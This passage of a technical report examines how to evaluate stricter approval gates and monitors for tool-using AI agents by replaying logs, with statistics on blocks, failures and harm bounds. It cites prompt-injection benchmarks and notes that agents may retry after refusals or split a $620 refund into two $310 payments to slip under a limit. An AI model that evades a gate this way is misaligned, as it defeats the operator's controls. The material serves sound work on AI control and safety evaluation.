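Applying the formula to the 80,000 calls would be worse, because it would treat them as independent when calls in a session share a customer, a task and an agent following one plan. The resulting interval, 0.26% to 0.34%, is too narrow. If a customer returns three expensive items and the agent refunds each one, the rule blocks all three calls for the same reason, so the second and third add very little information about how often customers run into the limit.

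*Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under strict limits on network access, privileges and files, and found that blocks can cluster strongly. About a third of the runs had at least one denial, and runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 network denials. Five of the 88 tasks with complete evidence accounted for half of all denials. Much of this clustering came from agents retrying after a refusal. A policy replay won't show such retries, because the newly blocked call succeeded in the original session, but tasks that need the same action many times will still produce clusters.

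A standard correction from survey statistics, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language-model tests, is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (average calls per session − 1)

Here ρ measures how alike the calls within a session are. When ρ is 0, the calls are unrelated and the design effect is 1. When ρ is 1, all the calls in a session have the same outcome, so with eight calls per session the design effect is 8, and the 80,000 calls carry no more information than 10,000 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the clustered standard error, which covers the range between these extremes, a "sliding scale".

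The naive standard error is too small even for the invented figures. Spread as evenly as possible over 150 sessions, the 240 blocks would fall one each in 60 sessions and two each in the other 90. If every session has eight calls, the correct standard error for the rate per call is then about 1.3 times the naive one, and a less even spread makes it larger. The operator can use software to make this correction. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole groups of observations instead of single ones. Here each group would be a session, or a customer if the same people come back often.

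Sometimes a replay finds no new blocks at all. With 10,000 independent sessions, the largest underlying rate that would still produce zero blocks 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − rate)^10,000 = 0.05

which is about 0.03%, or three sessions in 10,000. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of sessions. A zero therefore puts a ceiling on the rate, but it doesn't prove that the rule never blocks anyone.

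*BACGUARD* (2026), a paper on stopping unauthorised requests to web applications, reports such a ceiling. Its guard blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests, and the paper gives an upper bound of 0.22% on the rate of wrong blocks. The shortcut would give 0.17%, and the higher figure is consistent with a two-sided interval. However, a traffic generator produced the requests, so the bound applies to the kinds of request it was built to send, and real customers may send other kinds.

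A zero can also come from a broken replay. If the software reads the refund amount from the wrong field, it will find no refunds above $500. Adding a made-up session with a $5,000 refund is an easy way to check for this. If the replay misses that refund, its results for the other sessions are unreliable.

### What Google Cloud's simulator counts

Google Cloud has a simulator for deny policies, which are rules that forbid a principal (a user or service account) to use a permission. It retrieves 90 days of access logs and replays only the most recent attempt for each combination of principal, permission and resource. It reports "access revoked" if that attempt succeeded in the log and the simulated rules would block it.

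Each change in the report therefore represents one distinct access relationship. A service account that read a storage bucket 50,000 times counts once, and so does an employee who opened a file once. The simulator adds the date of the latest attempt and, as a rough guide to frequency, the number of days on which the principal tried to use the permission. It counts only attempts with the same result as the latest one. If an account used a permission successfully for weeks but its last attempt failed, the report omits that account's use of the permission.

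Uber makes a similar choice for speed, keeping each distinct combination of actor, action and resource but not how often it occurred. Uber reasons that knowing an access occurred is often enough for policy analysis. This makes sense for both companies, which mainly want to know whether anyone will lose access they need. One lost permission can do a lot of damage. Uber says an accidental rule change on a single gateway once left Uber Eats customers unable to modify their orders.

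Copying this design for an agent would ruin the counts. If the invented support agent issued every refund through one service account, with one permission, on one payment system, a month of refunds would shrink to a single record of the last one. The replay would find one change if that refund was for $620 and none if it was for $40. Neither result resembles 240 blocked calls in 150 sessions. Two calls to the same tool can differ in exactly the argument that the new rule tests, so an agent replay has to keep every call and its arguments.

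The simulator has other gaps that could lead a user to underestimate how much access a policy would remove. It doesn't review logs for some types of identity, including those that an outside identity provider manages. The logs it uses normally end a day before the simulation, and sometimes as much as ten days before, so a service that started last week could lose access without appearing in the report.

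### Rightly and wrongly blocked

So far the replay has found only where the two policies disagree. A newly blocked refund may be one the shop owed or one a fraudster talked the agent into, and either adds one to the count of new blocks. People have to review the blocked calls and label each block as right or wrong.

*TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, therefore separately counts harmless episodes with any block and those in which the guard blocked an authorised action and never approved it later. Of two guards it discusses, one blocked something in 24.7% of harmless episodes and the other in 2.6%. Some of those blocks were correct. The agent may have tried something the user never authorised, or skipped a required step, such as asking for confirmation, that would have let the same call pass. Reviewers need a way to record this last case, because the user's request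 is legitimate even though the block was right at that moment.

The useful test for labelling a block is whether the shop would have wanted the refund to go out, given what the agent could have known at that point. A reviewer who checks calls against the candidate policy instead will mark every block as right, because every refund above $500 breaks a $500 limit. Hiding the end of the session at first helps, because a reviewer who has read the customer's thanks may be inclined to approve the refund.

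In the invented example, reviewers label all 150 sessions by their first block:

| Invented sessions with a new block | Had succeeded | Had failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly blocked | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Wrongly blocked | 105 | 15 | 120 |
| Total | 130 | 20 | 150 |

In the 25 rightly blocked sessions that the log recorded as successes, the agent had paid a refund that the shop didn't owe and the customer had left happy. These shouldn't count as new failures. Of the wrongly blocked sessions, 15 had failed anyway, so the block can't have turned a success into a failure. In the other 105, the rule would have interrupted legitimate, successful work, and how many of those sessions would then have failed has to be estimated separately.

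With a few thousand blocked sessions, reviewers would label a random sample. They should sample sessions rather than calls, or a session with twenty blocks will be twenty times as likely to appear as a session with one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual approximate confidence intervals when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. For example, if reviewers label 50 blocks and find none wrong, the usual formula gives an interval of zero to zero, even though the true share of wrong blocks could still be almost 6%.

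Reviewers of blocked calls should write down their own label before seeing anyone else's, and at least two people should label some of the same sessions. Waghmare and Sufi openly describe a weaker review, of danger ratings for agent tools. One of the two authors rated 148 tools, but for 139 of them he approved an AI system's proposed ratings in batches. The final ratings matched the project's own draft in only 75 of the 148 cases, and Waghmare and Sufi do not call this independent agreement.

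Some wrong blocks have a minor technical cause, such as a capital letter in an email address. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, checked for this in a replay of 3,299 recorded calls. Ignoring differences in format and capitalisation changed none of 241 denials. Relaxing the more substantial mismatches would have let four real attacks through. The formatting check is worth running before the reviewers start, because it could save them from labelling the same error repeatedly.

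Some vendors offer a way to skip the reviewers. Raucle advises users who tighten a threshold that if no actions are newly allowed and some are newly blocked, the change "catches more without breaking anything you cared about".

The number of newly allowed actions shows whether the candidate policy is looser anywhere, but not whether its new blocks are right. A policy that blocks every call would pass a test for newly allowed actions, despite newly blocking a great many. The invented refund limit also passes, although it wrongly blocks 120 sessions.

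*AgentPolicyForge* used a guard's saved verdicts, which grade each call by severity, to compare blocking only at level 4 with blocking at level 2 and above. The second rule blocks everything the first one blocks and more, so nothing can be newly allowed, and the change would have passed Raucle's test as harmless. On the benchmark's standard tasks, successful attacks on the earliest version of the guard fell from 19.63% to 3.18%, while wrongly blocked harmless episodes rose from 3.55% to 14.58%. On tasks unlike those used in development, wrong blocks rose from 1.97% to 18.42%.

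The same Raucle post has better advice for testing new rules, which is to read the newly blocked prompts and see whether many look benign. But labelling the new blocks, however carefully, won't reveal harmful actions that the candidate policy still allows. To find those, the operator needs a sample of allowed calls or a set of known attacks.

### The Reversibility Classes replay

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi published a replay of both harmless runs and known attacks. It tested Reversibility Classes, their scheme for grading agent actions by how easily someone can undo them. The grades run from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). Their gate requires a person's approval before any action graded R2 or higher. It also has a session guard. Once the agent has read data, any call that could send data out is graded R4 unless every destination is on an approved list.

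They applied this gate to 2,158 recorded runs with 12,076 calls. Of these runs, 1,046 came from AgentDojo, which tests agents against malicious instructions hidden in their data, and 1,112 from τ²-bench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the model in all of them. In 1,209 runs there was no attack, and 949 contained an injected one. An "approval point" is a recorded call at which the gate would ask a person, so these are changes to "ask" and not blocks. The replay compared the session guard with simpler rules on the same records:

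| Rule | Approval points in 1,209 benign runs | Approval points in 949 injected runs | Attack actions gated, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 1,087 | 234 | 9 |
| Read/write rule | 1,895 | 744 | 18 |
| Session guard | 1,904 | 765 | 29 |
| Session guard, with copies saved before some file edits | 1,903 | 751 | 29 |
| Session guard, with web reads treated as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 688 | 18 |

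The main comparison is between the session guard and the read/write rule, which separates calls that only read from calls that change something. The guard covered all 29 attack actions, while the rule covered 18. In benign runs, the guard produced 1,904 approval points, compared with 1,895 for the rule. That 0.47% increase looks small for the added coverage.

The overall increase in benign approval points is only 0.47% because most of them come from runs where the two rules gave identical counts. These are the τ²-bench runs, which cover airline, retail and telecom service and account for 1,819 of the guard's 1,904 benign approval points. In the 97 benign AgentDojo runs, the count rose from 76 to 85, or about 12%. The guard added 13 approval points in tasks using Slack, a workplace chat service, and removed 4 in the office tasks. The extra prompts occurred in 9 of the 21 benign Slack runs,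 so a company whose agents work mostly in Slack would notice the change far more than the overall figure suggests.

Prompts would again have affected a much larger share of runs than of calls. The guard would have prompted on about 22% of the 8,761 benign calls, but about 85% of the 770 benign runs that originally succeeded would have had at least one prompt. Only 119 of those runs would have finished without one. The read/write rule did about as badly, with 118.

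The "29 of 29" figure excludes 18 successful attacks. The attack achieved its goal in 47 of the 949 injected runs, but Waghmare and Sufi could tie that result to a particular action in only 29 of them, either because the action contained the attacker's destination or because only one action could have been responsible. The guard's coverage of all 47 could therefore range from 62%, if it missed the harmful action in all 18 excluded runs, to 100%, if it caught them all. The same calculation gives the read/write rule a coverage of between 38% and 77%, so the two ranges overlap. Eleven of the 18 excluded runs were in Slack, the only setting where the two rules differed on the attributed attacks.

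All 11 of the guard's extra catches also depend on one modelling choice. The guard treats fetching a web page as a way for data to leave, since a web address can carry private information to whoever runs the site. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reads, coverage fell back to 18 of 29 and the benign count dropped by 13, the same number that the guard had added in Slack. The risk of a leak makes the stricter choice defensible, but an operator whose agents browse all day would have to decide whether the extra prompts are tolerable.

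Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge most of this. They say their data don't support the hope that the guard would reduce approvals in harmless work. They also list as limitations that the data cover only one model and one type of injected condition, and that they used their own judgement to match 106 benchmark tools to grades and to decide which action caused each attack. The replay also kept counting after the first approval point. Repeated attempts at the same task are correlated, and the paper reports no significance tests that assume they are independent.

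The benchmark designers chose the tasks, the tools and the share of attacks in these runs, so 1.57 approval points per benign run doesn't predict how often an operator's own agent would stop for approval in production. Waghmare and Sufi call for live trials that measure completed tasks, the burden of approvals and harm.

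## What the record can show after the first block

A replay can check every call in a recorded session against the candidate policy, but the session would have gone differently after the first block. If the gate had refused the $620 refund in the invented session s-04417, the agent might have offered a smaller amount, split the refund in two, or passed the customer to a colleague, none of which appears in the record.

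### Where the recorded session stops applying

Some notation makes the limit exact. Let hₜ be the history before step t, meaning the request and every call, result and refusal so far. Let aₜ be the action that the agent proposes at step t. The gate's verdict determines how the history grows:

allow: hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + aₜ + the tool's result

block: hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + aₜ + a refusal

The first block, b, is the smallest t at which the live policy allows aₜ and the candidate policy blocks it. Now compare the recorded session with the same session under the candidate policy, assuming for the moment that the candidate is stricter everywhere it differs:

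1. Both begin with the same request, so h₁ is the same.
2. The model chooses a₁ from h₁. If nothing in h₁ reveals which policy is in force, the recorded a₁ is as fair a sample of the agent's behaviour under the candidate policy as under the live one.
3. If both policies give the same verdict on a₁, the same text comes back to the model, and h₂ is the same too.
4. This continues up to step b, so the agent proposes a_b under either policy.
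5. At step b the live policy adds a result to the history and the candidate policy adds a refusal. From then on, the recorded actions respond to a history that the candidate policy would not have produced.

*agent-risk*, the October 2026 paper that works this out most fully, states the conditions behind steps 2 and 3. Only the gate may change, so the model, tools, users and sampling settings must stay the same. Nothing else, including the agent, may read which gate the operator has installed. The operator must also be able to recompute both verdicts from the recorded inputs.

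The argument fails almost immediately if the model changes along with the policy. When the researchers gave the old model and a new one the recorded inputs and random seeds of 99 sessions, the old model reproduced all of them and the new model reproduced none. An operator planning both changes should therefore record sessions with the new model before replaying the new policy.

If the candidate policy asks a person to approve a call and the person does, the tool returns its result and the recorded session still applies, apart from the delay. If the person refuses, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened, just as after a block. Because a blocked call leaves no result to replay, *agent-risk* advises operators to collect logs under the most permissive gate that is safe and test stricter gates by replaying those logs.

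The argument also assumes that sessions are independent. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), which studies ads on Microsoft's Bing search engine, similarly treats page views as independent, although users and advertisers react over weeks to what they have seen. It recommends tracking extra measures to check how well the assumption holds. For a support agent, the obvious measure is repeat contacts, because a customer who doesn't get a refund may open more sessions that aren't in any log.

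### Counting blocks

A recorded session and the same session run under the candidate policy are identical until the first new block. The session would therefore have at least one new block under the candidate policy if and only if its record contains an action that the policy would newly block. This makes the count of 150 sessions out of 10,000 in the invented example sound.

The record can't show how many calls the policy would block in live use. In the replay, the policy blocks 240 calls, of which 150 are first blocks and 90 come later in the same sessions. An agent whose first refund is refused may give up, so that the later calls never happen, or it may try the same call five more times. *Permission Denied* describes coding agents that retried after refusals. If the software stops a session after twenty denials, as Anthropic's does, the total could be anywhere from 150 to 3,000.

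| Quantity in the invented example | Stop-on-block | Continue-after-block |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a new block | 150 | 150 |
| New blocks in total | 150 | At least 150 |
| Failed sessions | Known once the operator decides how to count an ended session | Between 40 and 190 |

### Ending the session at the block

Stop-on-block avoids the problem because the session ends at the block, before the agent can respond to the refusal. The record contains everything up to that point. The evaluator still has to decide how to value a session that ends there.

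The value assigned to sessions that end at a new block can greatly change the estimated number of failures. In the invented example, 60 sessions failed. Of these, 20 were among the 150 with a new block, so the other 40 were in sessions that the candidate policy doesn't change. If every ended session counts as a failure, the total under the candidate policy is 40 + 150 = 190. If staff take over the ended sessions and settle 100 of them, the total is 40 + 50 = 90. The log can't show which total is right, because no session in it ended at a block of this kind.

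Once the operator has chosen a value, they can test many stopping rules on one set of complete records. A session recorded to its end shows where it would have stopped under a limit of $500, $400 or $300. *Sample Efficient Policy Search for Optimal Stopping Domains* (Goel, Dann and Brunskill, 2017) reuses data this way for problems where the only decision is when to stop a process that produces observations.

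The records also need to show the step at which any harm occurred. *agent-risk* illustrates this with a made-up session of four steps, numbered from 0. A monitor, a second model that rates how risky each call looks, scores the steps 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate that ends the session when a score exceeds 0.94 would end it at step 2, too late to prevent harm at step 1 but in time to prevent harm at step 3. A log that records only "harm occurred" doesn't show which case occurred, and collecting more sessions logged the same way won't help.

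The researchers tested stopping replay in a sandbox where an agent carried out tasks on a computer's command line. Harm meant an executed call that broke the sandbox's rules, for example by using the network or changing files outside the permitted folders. They recorded 1,000 sessions with a gate that let every call through, then replayed them with a gate that would stop at scores above 0.94. The replay predicted harm in 39 sessions. In 1,000 live runs with the gate on, harm occurred in 30. The live rate was 0.9 percentage points lower than predicted, with a 95% interval from 2.5 points lower to 0.7 points higher. This interval is within the 3-point margin the researchers had registered beforehand.

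A margin of 3 points is wide for a predicted rate of 3.9%. It is also wide for the test on airline customer service, as the paper acknowledges, because the gate removed only about 5 points of harm. In that test, replay predicted harm in 555 of 1,200 sessions and live runs produced 554. In a third test, with a stronger command-line agent, the predicted and live rates were also within 3 points of each other. The reasoning behind stopping replay implies that it should work if its conditions hold, so these tests mainly show that the software worked correctly and that nothing else changed much between the recorded and live runs.

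The sandbox gives a poor estimate of lost work, which is what an operator with an error budget cares about. In one of the logs, the command-line agent failed 87% of its tasks even without a gate, so a gate could turn few successes into failures.

When the log included the step at which each harm occurred, the researchers could certify from the 1,000 recorded sessions, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate under the stopping gate was at most 5.1%. Without that information, they had to assume that the harm always came before the stop, which raised the limit to 11.1%. With a log of 300 sessions, the limit rose from 6.4% to 15.9%.

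These figures also assume that a stopped session does no further harm. In the log of 1,000, the gate would have stopped 372 sessions before any harm. If a fraction p of those later caused harm anyway, the predicted rate would be

3.9% + 37.2% × p

which passes 10% once p exceeds about 0.16. The researchers declared that p was zero and didn't test it. In customer service it might not be. An agent that has cancelled a customer's old order and is stopped before placing the replacement leaves the customer worse off than if it had done nothing.

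### Off-policy evaluation

Most operators would rather let the agent continue after a refusal, so the missing part of the session matters. Statisticians have for decades studied a related problem called off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one way of choosing actions to estimate how another would perform. In their terms, the "policy" here includes the gate's choice between allowing a call and refusing it.

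Some counterfactual questions can be answered without statistics. Bottou and colleagues give the example of an image classifier. An engineer can find out how a new classifier would have done on last year's labelled images by running it on them and counting the errors. This works because the engineer knows every step between the change and the measurement. With a support agent, the gate's verdict affects the session's outcome through the model, the tools and the customer, and nobody can know what the customer would have said.

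When part of the path is unknown, randomness in the original data can make up for it. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, wanted to test new ways of choosing a news story for visitors to Yahoo's front page. The log showed whether a visitor clicked on the story displayed, but not whether the same visitor would have clicked on another. Their method requires a log in which the site picked stories uniformly at random:

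1. Take the next recorded visit and ask the new algorithm which story it would show.
2. If it picks the story that the visitor saw, keep the visit and count any click.
3. If it picks another story, discard the visit.

With 20 stories to choose from, the method keeps about one visit in 20. The estimate is unbiased because only chance determined whether the stories matched, so the visits kept are typical of all visits.

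Applying this method to an ordinary gate log gives a misleading answer. The live and candidate policies agree throughout 9,850 of the invented sessions, and 40 of those failed, a rate of 0.41%. The live policy's failure rate was 0.60%. The candidate policy seems to cut failures by a third only because the calculation discards every session in which the candidate would have blocked a refund. Refund size determined which sessions were discarded, so the rest aren't typical.

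Importance weighting uses more of the data. Instead of keeping or discarding a case, it counts each one in proportion to how much more or less likely it would be under the new policy:

weight = probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

Bottou and colleagues tried this on 22 million pages of Bing search results. For five weeks, the system multiplied the thresholds for showing advertisements prominently by a random number on each page. They reweighted those pages to estimate what would have happened if the thresholds had been higher or lower on average. They also lowered the thresholds by about 18% on a separate stream of live traffic, and the results closely matched the estimates.

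The weights exist only if the old policy sometimes did whatever the new one would do, which is called the overlap condition. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, point out that without overlap the weights become infinite and a model fitted to the recorded outcomes has to extrapolate to cases unlike any in the record.

For the $620 refund, the calculation looks like this:

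| Verdict | Probability under live policy | Probability under candidate policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 0 | 0 / 1 = 0 |
| Block | 0 | 1 | 1 / 0, undefined |

All 150 recorded sessions with a new block get a weight of zero. The sessions that should replace them, in which the agent received a refusal, would need an infinite weight, but the log contains none. Randomness in the agent's behaviour doesn't help. The agent might offer $450 on one occasion and $620 on another, but the live gate never refuses the $620.

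A gate that uses a language model may block a call on some runs and allow it on others, which leaves some overlap with the recorded session. If the candidate gate would block a particular call only one time in ten, the session still shows what happens when the call is allowed and gets a weight of 0.9 at that call. The outcome is unknown only for the remaining 0.1, when the gate blocks the call.

An operator could create overlap by refusing some large refunds at random. If the live gate had enforced the new limit in one session in ten, about 15 of the 150 sessions would contain real refusals, and each of those sessions would have a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10. One more or one fewer failure among them would change the estimate by ten failures. Drawing a new random number for every call would be worse, because an agent that tried three times would meet three refusals with a probability of 0.001,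 giving that session a weight of 1,000. The operator should therefore draw once for the whole session. This would still require turning away customers at random, which makes it a live experiment rather than a replay.

Recorded tool errors are an uncertain substitute for refusals. If the payment service sometimes failed, the log would show what the agent does when a refund doesn't go through. But an agent may reasonably retry after "service unavailable" and give up after "not permitted". *agent-risk* notes that treating two different messages as equivalent creates overlap only if the agent responds to them in the same way, which the logs alone can't confirm.

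Khan and colleagues suggest a more careful form of borrowing. They assume a limit on how fast the average outcome can change as cases become less alike. This produces a range instead of a single estimate, and loosening the limit widens the range. If the live policy already refused refunds above $2,000, the operator could use those refusals to estimate a range for the outcome of a refusal at $620. However, it is hard to measure how alike two support conversations are, and the method doesn't work on a log without any refusals.

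### Worst-case bounds

The operator can still work out how bad, or how good, the missing outcomes could possibly be. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach for surveys with missing answers. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) derives his bound from the law of total probability, which splits a rate into the part that the data cover and the part they don't. For failures under the candidate policy, with the agent free to continue after a block:

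failure rate = (rate in unblocked sessions × share unblocked) + (rate in blocked sessions × share blocked)

The record supplies everything except the failure rate in blocked sessions. Call that x. It isn't 20/150, the rate at which those sessions failed when the refunds went through, because x describes what would happen after a refusal. With the invented figures:

failure rate = (40 / 9,850) × 0.985 + x × 0.015 = 0.004 + 0.015x

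Since x is a rate, it lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives 0.4%, or 40 failures, and setting it to 1 gives 1.9%, or 190. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, which is the share of sessions with a new block.

Importance weighting gives the same range. Bottou and colleagues drop any case whose weight is too large to trust, then add back the most that the dropped cases could contribute. Here only the 9,850 unblocked sessions have usable weights, and they give a failure rate of 0.4%. The weights average 0.985 instead of 1, and the missing 1.5% could be all failures or none, so the range is 0.4% to 1.9%.

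More data of the same kind won't narrow this range. A log of a million sessions with the same proportions would estimate both ends more precisely, but they would still be 0.4% and 1.9%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that being unable to learn something from a kind of data is a different problem from having too little of it. Bottou and colleagues report the two kinds of uncertainty as separate intervals for this reason. Collecting more of the same data narrows the interval due to limited sample size, but the operator needs different data to narrow the one due to unexplored conditions.

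Worst-case bounds work much better for a stricter gate than for a comparison of two treatments, because the gate leaves most sessions exactly as they were. In a comparison of two treatments, each person receives only one, so the outcome under the other is never observed. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) shows the method, which fills in every unobserved outcome with 0 and then with 1. For a success-or-failure outcome, the resulting range is always 100 percentage points wide and can never rule out that the treatment makes no difference. Worst-case bounds have a reputation for being useless, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran considered them for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because the results were so conservative.

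The operator still can't tell from a range of 40 to 190 failures whether the candidate policy meets the objective, which permits 100. The policy meets it only if at most 60 of the 150 blocked sessions fail.

The operator can narrow the range by adding assumptions. The lower end of 40 is possible only if blocks rescue all 20 sessions that had failed, perhaps by stopping a refund on the wrong order and prompting the agent to find the right one. If the operator assumes that blocks never rescue a session, the lower end rises to 60. The reviewers found that 25 of the 130 successful sessions had paid refunds the shop didn't owe. If a correct refusal in those sessions doesn't count as a failure, the upper end falls to 165. The range still includes 100, so the operator needs evidence about how often agents recover after a refusal.

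The bounds also apply to sessions with several steps. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023), which covers testing computer simulations against real data, uses the recorded outcome when the recorded actions match the ones under test at every step, and the worst or best possible value when they don't. It also notes that this method can't bound the outcome among only those cases that would have reached some later state. For example, it can't bound how many customers would have left angry among those to whom the support agent would have offered a partial refund, because the record doesn't show who would have received that offer.

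Longer sessions give a gate more chances to block, which widens the bounds on the harm rate. In *agent-risk*, 600 command-line sessions ran for up to 40 steps. The researchers replayed a retry gate, which refuses the call and lets the agent try again. After one step, 77% of sessions had no block, and the bounds were 1.8% to 3.0%. After 40 steps, 57% had no block, and the bounds were 4.3% to 47.3%. For a gate that stopped the session instead, the estimate stayed at 4.3% from step 15 onward, or 6.7% if every session with an unknown outcome is counted as harmful.

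The paper's largest test compared such bounds with live results. It used 7,200 recorded sessions of a stronger agent and two retry gates, one much stricter than the other. The table also shows three shortcuts that an operator might be tempted to take:

| Harm rate | Looser gate, blocks in 14% of sessions | Stricter gate, blocks in 41% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds from the log | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
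| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Shortcut: treat every block as a stop | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Shortcut: ignore the gate | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Shortcut: delete blocked calls, keep the rest | 31.1% | 19.0% |

The live rates fell inside the bounds for both gates, and every shortcut missed by more than the registered margin of 1.5 points. Assuming that agents stop when blocked predicts too little harm, because real agents go on to do harmful things afterwards. Deleting the blocked calls and keeping the rest of the record predicts too much harm, by 2.3 and 2.5 points. This shortcut is the closest to an ordinary replay that continues past the first block.

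The researchers had decided in advance to approve a gate if harm was at most 25% and the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks. They couldn't decide on either gate from the bounds. If they had trusted the estimates that assumed a session ended at its first block, they would have approved the looser gate and rejected the stricter one, partly because those estimates put task success under the stricter gate at only 33.4%. The live runs led to the opposite decision on both gates. The researchers also reached the correct decisions without live trials by restarting the blocked sessions from saved states.

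### Telling the agent about the gate

Everything so far assumes that the agent doesn't know about the new gate. An operator may have good reasons to tell it. For example, an agent that knows about a $500 limit can avoid promising a customer $620. But knowing about the limit may also change how the agent behaves from its first step onward.

*agent-risk* tested this on 400 combinations of a command-line task and a random seed. The researchers ran each combination once with a gate that let everything through, once with a stopping gate the agent didn't know about, and once with the same stopping gate announced in the agent's prompt. They then compared the live gates with a replay of logs that contained no announcement.

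The unannounced gate stopped 153 of the 400 sessions. The announced gate stopped 181, or 7 percentage points more, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 12.0 points. The replay had predicted 152 stopped sessions, 7.25 points below the announced gate's rate. That prediction was almost exactly right for the gate the agent didn't know about, but clearly too low for the one it did. The harm rate was the same with and without the announcement, at 10 sessions in 400.

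The experiment doesn't explain why the warning led to more stops. According to the paper, it can't separate the agent's anticipation of the gate from other effects of adding text to a prompt. The result also comes from one wording, one agent and one sandbox, and a different announcement might well reduce the number of stops. Either way, the operator can't use the replay to predict the size or direction of the change.

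Announcing the limit to the agent also undermines the bounds. The range of 40 to 190 failures assumes that the 9,850 unblocked sessions would stay the same, but an agent that knows about the limit might handle any of them differently. It might split a $620 refund into two payments of $310, which the gate would allow, or become reluctant to issue a $480 refund that the policy allows. We then can't infer anything about the number of failures from the records without some assumption about how the agent responds.

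According to *agent-risk*, test results carry over only to cues that were present in the test. So an operator who plans to announce the limit can add the announcement to the agent's prompt while the live policy is still in force, and record new sessions. The agent will already be reacting to the announcement in those sessions, so replaying the limit on them is valid up to the first block. The announcement will also affect real customers, so the operator should watch the failure rate from the day it is added.

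## Estimating which sessions would fail

In the invented example, the records alone leave between 40 and 190 failed sessions, because none of them shows what the agent does after a refusal. To narrow that range, the operator has to predict how the 150 sessions with a new block would end. Three rules are available:

| Rule | Assumption | Invented failures |
|---|---|---|
| All-fail | No session recovers from a block | 60 + 130 = 190 |
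| Dependence | A session fails only if its result depended on the blocked action | 60 + the number of the 130 that depended on it |
| Recovery rate | Sessions recover as often as those in which someone measured the rate, r | 60 + 130 × (1 − r) |

All three estimates start with the 60 recorded failures and add the number of the 130 successful sessions with a new block that are expected to fail. They assume that the 20 blocked sessions that had already failed would still fail, which is slightly pessimistic.

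The all-fail rule is correct under stop-on-block if the operator counts every ended session as a failure. Under continue-after-block, it usually overestimates failures, because an agent may only need to ask the customer for confirmation and try again. It is still worth computing first, because the operator needs no better estimate if even the all-fail count meets the objective.

The dependence rule requires someone to read the sessions, and it can either overcount or undercount failures. It overcounts when the agent would have found another way to do something it needed to do. It undercounts when the agent would have failed after a refusal that shouldn't have mattered, for instance by telling the customer that it can't help.

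The recovery-rate rule uses evidence about what agents do after a block. Its estimates are misleading when that evidence comes from a different kind of block, and it predicts how many sessions would fail, but not which ones.

### Tracing dependence within a session

To apply the dependence rule, a reviewer asks whether later calls used the blocked call's output, whether the agent needed the action at all, and whether it had a permitted route to the same end. Here is the whole of the invented session s-04417, in which a customer had returned a coffee machine:

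| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_customer` | customer-2093 |
| 2 | `get_order` | A-1882, coffee machine, $620 |
| 3 | `get_parcel` | Delivered |
| 4 | `check_return` | Machine back at the warehouse |
| 5 | `get_refund_terms` | Full refund due |
| 6 | `issue_refund` | $620 refunded, reference R-5530 |
| 7 | `send_email` | Receipt quoting R-5530 |
| 8 | `close_ticket` | Closed as "refunded" |

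The candidate policy blocks step 6. Step 7 copies the refund reference from step 6's result, and a program can detect this by searching later arguments for values that first appeared in that result. Step 8 copies nothing, but closing the ticket as "refunded" makes sense only if the refund went out. The model reads every earlier result before it proposes a call, so a search for copied values can show that a later step depends on step 6 but can't rule it out.

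If the operator deleted only the refund from the record, the customer would get a receipt for money the shop never sent. Even if the session had ended at step 6, its result would still depend on the refund, because that is what the customer came for.

The agent needed this refund, because steps 4 and 5 show that the shop owed the money. If an employee had already refunded the order by hand that morning, the agent would not have needed it, and the block would have prevented a double payment.

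The agent's other tools determine whether there was a permitted route. Suppose it also has `request_staff_refund`, which puts a refund in a queue for a person to approve, and the candidate policy doesn't restrict that tool. If the agent uses the queue and staff pay promptly, the session still reaches an acceptable result. Two refunds of $310 would also pass the gate but defeat the purpose of the limit, so the operator shouldn't count them as a recovery.

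The reviewer can therefore establish that this session depended on the refund and that a permitted route existed, but can't tell from the record whether the agent would have taken that route.

*Permission Denied* gives some idea of how often a task can still be solved with permitted actions when a policy blocks one solution. Before interpreting its coding agents' results, the researchers ran the reference solutions for all 89 tasks under the strict setting. These worked for 50 tasks. For another 32, the reference solution failed, but the researchers could write one that used only permitted actions, for instance by getting a software package from an allowed site instead of a blocked one. The last 7 tasks required something the setting forbids, so they had no solution.

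| Tasks | Success without restrictions | Success under the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution still works (50) | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| Only another permitted route works (32) | 70.3% | 54.5% |

This sorting predicted where most of the additional failures would occur. Excluding the 7 impossible tasks, 83.5% of them were in the group of 32 tasks whose usual route was blocked. Agents still succeeded in more than half of the runs in that group, so an operator who expected all 32 tasks to fail would have been badly wrong. Assuming that agents always find the permitted route would also have been wrong, by about 16 percentage points.

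An agent that takes another route can also succeed without getting credit. One task asked agents to build the database program SQLite. Under the strict setting they couldn't write to the usual installation folder, so many of them built it in their own workspace. The original check didn't cover the workspace, and every run was scored as a failure. When the researchers broadened the check to include it, 80.6% of the runs passed. A shop that defines success as a completed `issue_refund` call would likewise count every refund its staff paid from the queue as a failure.

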